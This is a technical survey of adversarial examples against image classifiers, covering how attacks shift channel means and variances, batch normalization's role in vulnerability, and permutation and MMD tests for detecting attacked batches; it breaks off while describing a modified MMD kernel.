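# Batch-level feature statistics as a signal for detecting and resisting adversarial examples

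## Adversarial examples, channel statistics and batch normalization

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of successive layers that each turn one set of numbers into another. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. People usually don't notice the change, but it tends to shift the averages and spread of the numbers inside the network. Researchers have tried to detect attacks from these shifts, and to change the statistics so that the classifier labels the picture correctly.

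### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a simple linear model to explain why a change too small to see can alter a model's answer. The model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. An attacker moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. This changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

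The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how change is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common measures: $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value. Most research on channel statistics uses $L_\infty$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it is usually 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, uses these budgets on the grounds that no change within them should alter an image's true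 label.

Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, which is large when the network's output is far from the true label. Four attacks recur in the literature.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss. It then moves every pixel in that direction by the full budget $\epsilon$ in a single step, giving $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, brings the image back within the budget if the step exceeded it.

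The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It minimizes the size of the change together with a penalty that pushes the model towards the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attacks succeeded on every image. Some papers use "CW" for a different attack, which takes only the loss function from this one and runs it inside PGD with a fixed budget.

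*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, the third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

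Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size. An attack gives an upper bound, because an image counts as robust until some attack finds an error on it, so a better attack can only lower the score. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is named. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

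That network was the product of adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues write as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part attacks the current network, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. In practice the developer runs PGD on each training batch and trains on the result. Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. When the perturbation budget was large, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Their network reached 87.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

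Both numbers have risen considerably since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for the 8/255 budget. They average 87.49% accuracy on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. The most robust model therefore still fails on about a quarter of the images under attack, and a defence based on channel statistics has to be judged against that level.

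Several defences in this field add random noise, which makes their robustness harder to measure. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude classifiers with a random component from their leaderboard because randomness makes the gradients noisy and standard attacks much less effective, often without making the model much more robust. A high score under a standard attack is therefore weaker evidence for these defences than for a deterministic network. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a better test.

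### Three statistics of one channel

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. A channel is one of these parallel grids, and a layer may have hundreds of them. In the notation of Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, $z_{b,c}^{i,j}$ is the value at row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $c$ for image $b$. If the grid has height $H$ and width $W$, the per-image channel mean and standard deviation are

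$$\mu_{b,c} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} z_{b,c}^{i,j}, \qquad \sigma_{b,c} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\big(z_{b,c}^{i,j}-\mu_{b,c}\big)^2}$$

The mean measures how strongly the filter responds over the whole image, and the standard deviation measures how much that response varies across the image. Both can be computed from a single image.

Networks usually process images in batches, and a batch of $B$ images gives $B$ such means for each channel. The spread across the batch is how much these $B$ means vary, measured for instance by their standard deviation. The spread of the $B$ per-image standard deviations is defined in the same way.

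Pooled batch statistics are the mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ of all $B\times H\times W$ values in channel $c$, regardless of which image each value comes from.

Papers often write "feature mean" or "feature variance" for any of these, although they can behave quite differently. A short identity connects them. The distance of a value from the pooled mean splits into two parts, its distance from the mean of its own image and the distance of that mean from the pooled mean:

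$$z_{b,c}^{i,j}-\mu_c = \big(z_{b,c}^{i,j}-\mu_{b,c}\big) + \big(\mu_{b,c}-\mu_c\big)$$

Square both sides and average over all positions and images. The cross term disappears, because the deviations within one image sum to zero. What remains is

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sigma_{b,c}^2 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \big(\mu_{b,c}-\mu_c\big)^2$$

The pooled variance is the average per-image variance plus the variance of the per-image means.

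Suppose three images have means of 1, 2 and 3 in one channel, each with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled mean is 2. The pooled variance is the average per-image variance, 1, plus the variance of the means, $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$, which gives 1.67. The table compares this batch with three invented variations.

| Batch | Per-image means | Per-image standard deviations | Spread of the means | Pooled mean | Pooled variance |
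|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Means drawn together | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.41 | 2 | 1.17 |
| All means raised | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Equal means, more contrast | 2, 2, 2 | 1.29, 1.29, 1.29 | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |

A detector that tracked only the pooled mean would miss the second batch, and one that tracked only the spread would miss the third. The last batch has the same pooled statistics as the original, but its three images no longer differ in their means. When a paper reports that an attack makes "the variance" smaller, readers therefore need to check which variance it measured.

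The three quantities are also computed from very different amounts of data. With three images and 8-by-8 grids, the pooled mean averages 192 values, while the spread of the means is computed from three values. For a batch of one image, the spread is zero by definition, and the pooled statistics equal the per-image ones.

### Batch normalization

Pooled statistics matter because many networks already compute them. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a layer that standardizes each channel during training. With this layer, an ImageNet classifier reached the same accuracy in as little as a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the gain to a more stable distribution of inputs to each layer, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the reason is still debated. Another explanation is that the method makes the loss a smoother function of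 the weights.

During training, the layer first computes the pooled mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ of each channel over the current batch. It then subtracts the mean from every value and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Finally it applies a scale and a shift, $\gamma_c\hat z+\beta_c$, with one pair of numbers per channel that the network learns along with its other weights. Without this last step, every channel would have mean 0 and variance 1 whether or not that suited the next layer. With it, the network can even restore the original values if that works best.

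During training, the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. In the original batch of the table, a value of 3 becomes $(3-2)/1.29 = 0.77$. If the other images are brighter, so that the pooled mean is 4 and the variance is unchanged, the same value becomes $-0.77$. Ioffe and Szegedy found this randomness helpful in training, but at test time they wanted the output for an image not to depend on the rest of the batch.

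The layer therefore switches to stored statistics when training ends. The usual way to obtain them is a running average, which Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, write as an update after every training batch:

$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{run}} + m\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

and likewise for the standard deviation (many implementations store the variance instead). If $m$ is 0.1, a running mean of 2 and a batch mean of 3 give a new running mean of 2.1. At test time the running statistics no longer change, and the layer reduces to one fixed multiplication and one fixed addition per channel.

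This switch has consequences under attack. Suppose the running mean is 2 and the running variance 1.67, and an attack raises every value of the channel by 0.5. The layer still subtracts 2, so the normalized values it passes to the next layer are 0.39 too high. However, if the network was trained on clean images, its running statistics record what each channel normally looks like, and a defender can compare new inputs with them.

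*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) normalizes each example using the mean and standard deviation over all units of a layer. It therefore works on a single example, needs no running statistics, and uses the same computation in training and at test time. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri, 2025) writes the common normalization methods as one formula in which only the set of averaged values differs. Batch normalization averages over images and positions, separately for each channel. Layer normalization averages over channels and positions, separately for each image. Instance normalization averages over positions alone, so its statistics are exactly the per-image channel mean and standard deviation. Group normalization averages over positions and a group of channels, separately for each image. Because layer normalization computes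 its statistics across channels, an attack that changes one channel also changes the normalized values of all the others.

### Detection and defence

Detectors and defences in the narrower sense need different evaluation metrics. A detector flags suspected adversarial inputs without changing the classifier's predictions, while a defence changes the features, or the network that computes them, to make the predictions correct.

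Two measures of a detector are the share of adversarial inputs it flags and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold lowers both, so many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing gives 50%. AUROC is a general measure of detection. Caetano and colleagues, for example, report 95.5% for telling corrupted ImageNet pictures, such as blurred ones, from normal ones. Some detectors judge a whole batch with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Their score is the test power, the probability that the test flags a batch containing adversarial examples.

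AUROC can overstate how well a detector would work in practice. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches them all with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 inputs, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

Researchers evaluate a defence on both clean accuracy and robust accuracy, since a network can raise one by lowering the other. This practice has changed little since AutoAttack appeared. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which adds a module to adversarially trained networks, reports clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, PGD (20 and 100 steps), CW and AutoAttack.

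Good results at detecting adversarial examples do not carry over to resisting them, or vice versa. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors catch AutoAttack's examples at 8/255 almost perfectly, and argued from this that the standard benchmark is unrealistically strong. However, AutoAttack is designed only to cause misclassification, not to evade detection. Fooling the classifier and the detector at once is harder, and near-perfect detection of AutoAttack does not measure how much harder.

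## How attacks change channel means and standard deviations

Attacks on image classifiers change the statistics of hidden channels, but the direction of the change varies across published measurements. The images in an attacked batch became more alike in one adversarially trained network and more different in other networks. The studies also differ in what they measure, as some compare pooled batch statistics and others compare the images within a batch.

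### Pooled statistics of attacked batches

In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) altered the CIFAR-10 validation images with PGD, passed them through a trained ResNet-20 (a 20-layer convolutional network), and computed the pooled mean and variance of every channel in each batch. These values differed from the running statistics that the network had stored in training. A channel that differed in one batch tended to differ in the same way in the others, although the size of the difference varied between batches and attacks.

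This repetition suggests a systematic shift, not just sampling noise. It doesn't show that the attack caused the whole shift, because the plot covers only attacked images and other batches can also deviate from the running statistics. For example, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) compares two randomly chosen batches with the running statistics of an adversarially trained ResNet-152. In the 20 channels plotted, the batch means had converged to the running means but the variances still differed, so a variance mismatch in such a network is weak evidence of an attack.

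Comparisons between two networks are harder to interpret because the networks have different weights, so their filters would respond differently even to the same image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, trained one ResNet-26 on clean ImageNet images and another on adversarial examples. The running means and variances in the 15th layer differed clearly, which they took as evidence that clean and attacked images come from different distributions.

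Some networks keep separate batch normalization layers for clean and attacked images, and each layer learns its own scale and shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found that earlier plots comparing statistics across the two sets of layers mixed the effect of the attack with the effect of the learned scale and shift. When they held the scale and shift fixed, the clean and attacked statistics of 20 random channels were close together, and the gap was about as large as the one that random noise of the same magnitude produced.

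That result comes from ResNet-18 networks trained on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images together, and this training may keep the shift small. A small change in pooled statistics also doesn't rule out a larger change in how the images within a batch differ from one another.

### Narrower spread in an adversarially trained network

In 2025, Wang and colleagues instead measured per-image means and standard deviations in a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with MLCAT-WP, a variant of adversarial training. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with the $L_2$ version of CW and with 100 steps of PGD, each step one tenth of the 8/255 budget. They then plotted the distributions of the means and standard deviations over the images, averaged over 512 channels.

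PGD barely moved the centre of the distribution of means, but the distribution narrowed steadily as the attack took more steps. PGD also narrowed the distribution of standard deviations and lowered its centre. CW reduced the spread of both statistics too. Wang and colleagues infer that attacked images lose some of the differences the network needs to distinguish them, and built a defence that uses random noise to widen the spread again.

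The plots show the direction of the change but give no number for its size. Averaging over channels can also hide a shift. If an attack raises the mean of one channel and lowers that of another by the same amount, the average does not change. So the steady centre is compatible with the differences in individual channels that Awais and colleagues found.

If the same narrowing occurs within individual channels, both parts of the pooled variance fall, so the pooled variance should fall too. Wang and colleagues call the shift universal, but these plots all come from one adversarially trained network, and their case for a general effect depends on a mathematical argument.

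### The convex-hull argument

The argument has three propositions, each of which is supposed to hold "with a high probability". Write $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for the per-image means and variances of the clean images, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'^2$ for those of the attacked ones. Then

$$\mathrm{var}(\mu')\le \mathrm{var}(\mu), \qquad \mathbb{E}(\sigma'^2)\le \mathbb{E}(\sigma^2), \qquad \mathrm{var}(\sigma'^2)\le \mathrm{var}(\sigma^2)$$

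In words, an attack makes the means more alike, lowers the average variance within an image, and makes those variances more alike.

The proof assumes that the model has some robustness and that every adversarial example lies in the convex hull of the clean examples. The convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages, so each attacked example can be written as

$$x_i'=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

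Taking the mean of an image is a linear operation, so the attacked means are the same weighted averages of the clean means, $\mu'=W\mu$. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attack leaves the average of the means unchanged. For $N$ images, this gives

$$\mathrm{var}(\mu)-\mathrm{var}(\mu')=\frac{1}{N}\,\mu^\top(I-W^\top W)\,\mu$$

The first proposition holds whenever the right-hand side is not negative. To argue that this is likely, Wang and colleagues consider an attack with unlimited steps. If each step replaces the images with weighted averages of one another, the images should eventually converge to a single point, where the variance is zero. Wang and colleagues expect a real attack, which covers only the beginning of this process, to lower the variance too.

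The two assumptions do not prevent the variance from rising. Suppose that each of six images consists of a single value, which is also its mean, and that the clean values are $-1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1$. Their average is 0 and their variance is 0.333. An attack moves three of them to $-0.9$ and three to $0.9$. Every new value lies between $-1$ and $1$, so it is inside the convex hull, and the average is still 0, but the variance has risen to 0.81. Smaller moves can also raise it. If the four middle values move to $-0.1, -0.1, 0.1, 0.1$ and the outer two stay the same, the variance rises from 0.333 to 0.340.

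What is missing is a limit on how much each clean image contributes. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so

$$\sum_i \mu_i'^2\le\sum_j c_j\,\mu_j^2, \qquad c_j=\sum_i w_{ij}$$

Here $c_j$ is the total weight of clean image $j$ in all the attacked images. If every $c_j$ equals 1, the variance cannot rise. In the example, nearly all the weight for six new values must come from the images at $-1$ and $1$. Something similar could happen in a real attack that pushed many images towards a few extreme members of another class.

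The other two propositions also have gaps. The proof that the average variance falls uses an inequality that holds only if $I-W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalues, which the assumptions don't guarantee. The third proposition relies entirely on the limit of infinitely many steps. Even in that limit, the images need not shrink to one point. If they form two groups and each step averages only within a group, they shrink to two points, which can have different variances.

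Wang and colleagues also offer a geometric reason for "high probability". The variance falls if the vector of new means lies inside a certain sphere, and they argue that at least half of the cube of possible new means is inside it. They illustrate this in two dimensions, but the cube has one dimension for every image, and the claim fails when there are many images. For example, 1,000 clean means that follow a normal distribution with variance 1 typically range from about $-3.2$ to $3.2$. If 1,000 values are drawn uniformly at random from that range, their variance is about 3.4, so nearly all of the cube lies outside the sphere. This doesn't show that attacks increase the variance, since the means an attack produces are not drawn at random.

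The hull assumption is doubtful for images. Wang and colleagues justify it with another two-dimensional drawing, in which an attack moves a point towards a neighbouring class and the point stays among the clean ones, but high-dimensional data are much sparser. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so nearly every image is a corner of the hull. If a change to a corner image stays inside the hull, the opposite change leaves it. The hull of 1,000 images also spans at most 999 of the 3,072 dimensions, so most small changes to an image would leave it.

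It is also unclear which layer the argument describes. If $x$ is the image, the propositions are about average pixel values and don't carry over to the hidden layers, which are nonlinear. If $x$ is a set of hidden features, the propositions require the attacked features to lie in the hull of the clean features, which an argument about small changes to pixels does not establish. The narrowing has therefore been measured in one network but not shown to follow from how attacks work.

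### Wider spread under attack

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found the opposite while developing a detector for batches of inputs. They used the features just before the final classification layer, and measured spread by comparing images in pairs. A Gaussian kernel turns the distance between two feature vectors into a similarity, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The spread of a batch is

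$$V = 1-\text{average similarity of two different images}$$

Attacked batches had a markedly higher $V$ than clean batches, with clear separation between the two groups. In a further test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Zhou and colleagues measured the change in $V$ at a budget of only 1/255. It was 0.046 under AutoAttack, 0.070 under CW, 0.080 under PGD and 0.140 under FGSM. These are absolute values, so they don't show whether $V$ rose or fell. Zhou and colleagues write that attacked images may become more or less dispersed, and their detector squares the difference to respond to both.

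| | Wang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | PreAct ResNet-18, adversarially trained | Standard classifiers, apparently with ordinary training |
| Features | Means and standard deviations of 512 channels | Feature vector before the final layer |
| Measure of spread | Variation between images after averaging over channels | Average dissimilarity of pairs of images |
| Change under attack | Narrower | Wider in the plotted batches, direction not given for the individual attacks |

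Differences in training may explain the opposite results. An attack on an adversarially trained network may move an image's features only a little way, into the region between two classes. If this happens to many images, their features end up closer together. In an ordinary network, the same budget can move the features much further, perhaps past the other class and out of the range of clean images. This explanation would fit both findings and the hull assumption, which Wang and colleagues make only for models with some robustness. It is still a conjecture, because neither paper compares the spread in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same network.

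In a related explanation, Zhou and colleagues propose that attacks push images off the "manifold" of clean data, the region of feature space that normal images occupy. They tested their measure on artificial two-dimensional points. It rose when they spread the points out and stayed near zero when they only moved them closer to the decision boundary. This confirms that the measure responds to spread, but not that real attacks change it by pushing images off the manifold.

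The opposite signs could also come from the measures themselves. In a standard ResNet, the features before the final layer are the per-image means of the last set of channels, so both groups may be measuring nearly the same numbers. When the feature vectors are close together compared with the width of the kernel, $V$ is roughly proportional to the sum of the variances of all channels. Wang and colleagues instead plot an average over the channels. If they average before comparing images, differences in opposite directions cancel.

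Suppose image A has means of 1 and 1 in two channels, and image B has means of 3 and 3. Averaging over channels gives 1 for A and 3 for B, and each channel has a variance of 1 across the two images. An attack changes A's means to 0 and 4, and B's to 4 and 0. Both averages are now 2, so their spread has fallen to zero, while the variance of each channel has risen to 4. Whether this happens in real networks is untested. A direct test would compute the spread of each channel separately, in both kinds of network under the same attacks.

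The effect also depends on the attack. FGSM changed $V$ three times as much as AutoAttack, and PGD narrowed the distributions further with each additional step. A detector that flagged only unusually narrow batches would miss the attacks that Zhou and colleagues plotted. Similarly, a defence that widens the spread has little justification in a network where attacks have already made it too wide.

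### Batch normalization as a cause of vulnerability

Because batch normalization relies on channel statistics, several groups have asked whether it makes networks easier to attack. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained networks with and without it. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020), Benz, Zhang and Kweon repeated the comparison with other networks and perturbation limits. The table gives percentage accuracies for some of these pairs of networks, all of which had standard training. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

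| Study | Data and network | PGD budget | Clean accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | SVHN, VGG8 | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | 92.6 → 94.5 | 27.1 → 10 |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG8 | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | 87.9 → 88.7 | 52.9 → 35.7 |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG13 | $L_\infty$, 0.03 | 91.7 → 93.0 | 40.3 → 28.5 |
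| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | $L_\infty$, 1/255 | 92.2 → 95.6 | 49.3 → 36.4 |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $L_2$, 0.25 | 71.6 → 76.5 | 28.0 → 19.5 |

Batch normalization raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under attack in every pair, across datasets and architectures. The budgets of the two studies are not directly comparable, because Galloway and colleagues applied theirs to standardized pixel values. They also note that their tests were not meant as a formal security evaluation. Batch normalization made random noise more harmful on CIFAR-10, but not in all the ImageNet networks.

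Galloway and colleagues blame a loss of information. Normalization gives every channel the same mean and variance, so the network can no longer use differences in either. They add that stacked layers amplify each image's dependence on the rest of its batch. This dependence ends with training, so it can only explain what the network learns, not how the network responds to an attack at test time.

Awais and colleagues blame the running statistics, which come from clean images and become inaccurate under attack. They found that networks resisted attacks better when they normalized with the statistics of the attacked batch. But inaccurate running statistics cannot be the whole explanation, because Benz and colleagues found the same vulnerability with normalization methods that store no statistics. Under an $L_2$ attack with a budget of 0.25, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 kept 29.2% accuracy without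 normalization, 9.2% with batch normalization, 10.8% with instance normalization, 7.2% with layer normalization and 6.4% with group normalization.

Zhang and colleagues normalized attacked images with the statistics of clean ones during adversarial training with a budget of 16/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% when attacked images had their own statistics. A network can apparently adapt to mismatched statistics if the mismatch is also present during training.

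Benz and colleagues argue that normalization helps networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label on clean images but that a small change can reverse. To test this, they compared the gradient of the loss at an image with the gradient at a slightly altered copy. The two were less similar in networks with batch normalization, so the response of these networks changes more abruptly around each image. Normalization can also reduce robustness without improving accuracy. On ImageNet, instance normalization reduced the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 71.6% to 68.0% and its accuracy under attack from 28.0% to 13.7%.

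The evidence is less clear for adversarially trained networks. Benz and colleagues found that batch normalization had little influence on gradient similarity in such networks on CIFAR-10. But *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* reports that removing it from a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of clean and attacked ImageNet images raised clean accuracy from 59.3% to 74.1% and accuracy under PGD from 13.6% to 23.6%. The network without batch normalization also used weight standardization to keep training stable, so the gains may not come from the removal alone.

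Adjusting batch normalization layers can also make a vulnerable network more robust. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) adversarially fine-tuned only these layers in networks that had ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and the networks became moderately robust. Training only these layers in a network with random weights gave no meaningful robustness. The features learned in ordinary training are therefore fragile, but rescaling and shifting them can make them somewhat more robust.

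The most recent explanation is mathematical. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, study the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. They prove that for suitably chosen weights in a network of $m$ layers with batch normalization, it is at least

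$$C e^{\gamma m}$$

with positive constants $C$ and $\gamma$. Sensitivity can therefore grow exponentially with depth, even if the weights of each layer do not lengthen any vector. The proof uses two almost identical batches. In one, some features are exact combinations of others, and in the other a tiny change breaks this pattern. Each normalization can enlarge the part that breaks the pattern, until the two outputs are far apart.

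The theorem describes a worst case with specially chosen weights, and its layers normalize with the statistics of the current batch. A deployed classifier normally uses running statistics, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it. Soleymani and colleagues also tested a prediction of the theory on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Noise that added new patterns to an image lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise made only from patterns already in the image. These tests support the proposed mechanism, but they used random noise, so they don't show how much it contributes to the success of actual attacks.

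## Testing a batch of inputs for signs of attack

Attacks change how features are distributed, so a defender can look for them with a two-sample test that compares recent inputs with clean ones. The test needs a reference set of clean inputs, a window of recent queries, a statistic that measures how much the two sets differ, and a threshold above which the difference counts as suspicious. An online service could queue incoming queries and run the test whenever 50 have arrived.

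### The permutation test

Two sets of clean images never look exactly alike, so the threshold has to allow for differences that arise by chance. A classical test would assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and calculate the threshold from that assumption. A permutation test gets it from the images themselves. With $n$ reference images and $m$ queries, it works as follows:

1. Compute the statistic for the real reference set and the real queries.
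2. Pool all $n+m$ images and shuffle them.
3. Treat the first $n$ as the reference set and the other $m$ as the queries, and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat the shuffle $R$ times and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

If this happens $c$ times, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+c}{R+1}$$

and the test flags the window when $p$ is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$. Zhou and colleagues use $\alpha=0.05$ and 100 shuffles, so their test flags a window when at most four shuffled values reach the real one.

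Suppose each image has a single feature. The five reference images have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the two queries have 9 and 10. The statistic is the distance between the two groups' averages, which is 6.5 here. There are 21 ways to pick two of the seven values as queries, and none of the other 20 gives a distance this large. If all seven values came from the same distribution, every split would be equally likely, and the chance of getting the most extreme one would be 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The test would therefore flag the queries at the 5% level.

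The same reasoning gives the false-alarm rate in general. When the queries are clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, so the real split is one more random split. Its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the $R+1$ values, so with $R = 100$ shuffles it lands in the top five with probability 5/101. The shape of the feature distribution affects the test's power but not its false-alarm rate.

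The argument requires clean queries and reference images to be interchangeable, which they are not if the reference photographs come from a different camera or the 50 queries are successive frames of one video. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test separately, so a service that receives a million clean queries a day and tests them in windows of 50 would run 20,000 tests and raise about 1,000 false alarms. With 100 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/101, so a false-alarm rate lower than that needs more shuffles.

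### Maximum mean discrepancy

The permutation test works with any statistic, but some statistics detect attacks much better than others. The early work used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For clean inputs $x, x'$ and queries $y, y'$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

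The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the clean inputs, plus the average similarity within the queries, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups, with similarity measured by a kernel function. If both groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the distributions are the same, so with unlimited data MMD would detect any difference between them.

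In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) studied how much data detection takes in practice. They argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. This is not strictly true, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary inputs. They applied MMD with a Gaussian kernel to the inputs themselves rather than to the classifier's features, using handwritten digits (MNIST), Android malware and medical data. They counted an attack as detected only if the test flagged all 200 of the batches they drew.

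The test detected the attack with 50 or fewer adversarial inputs in nine of eleven combinations of dataset and attack. It needed 100 for an attack on MNIST that alters about 20 pixels of each digit. Even with 500 inputs, it missed an attack on decision trees that changes one pixel on average. The attacks that were easier to detect made large changes. The FGSM attack on MNIST, for instance, could change each pixel by up to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 70/255.

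Grosse and colleagues also measured how various alterations to MNIST images affected MMD. It was 0.105 between ordinary training and test images, but rose to 0.603 after the FGSM attack and 1.021 after a simple blur. A high MMD therefore shows that the images have changed, but not that someone has attacked them.

They also tried grouping the inputs by class, which in some cases lowered the number required. Grouping by the original label does better in their table, but in the text they favour grouping by the label that the classifier assigns, which is the only one a defender knows.

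Grosse and colleagues conceded that attacks based on optimization could defeat their approach. In a 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that the MMD test usually failed to separate clean from adversarial images.

### Three changes to the MMD test

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and saw the same failure. They attributed the failure to how earlier researchers had used MMD, and made three changes.

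The first concerns the kernel. A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats all pixel differences alike, whether or not they matter to the classifier. Gao and colleagues replaced it with

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-a)\,s(x,y)+a\big]\,q(x,y)$$

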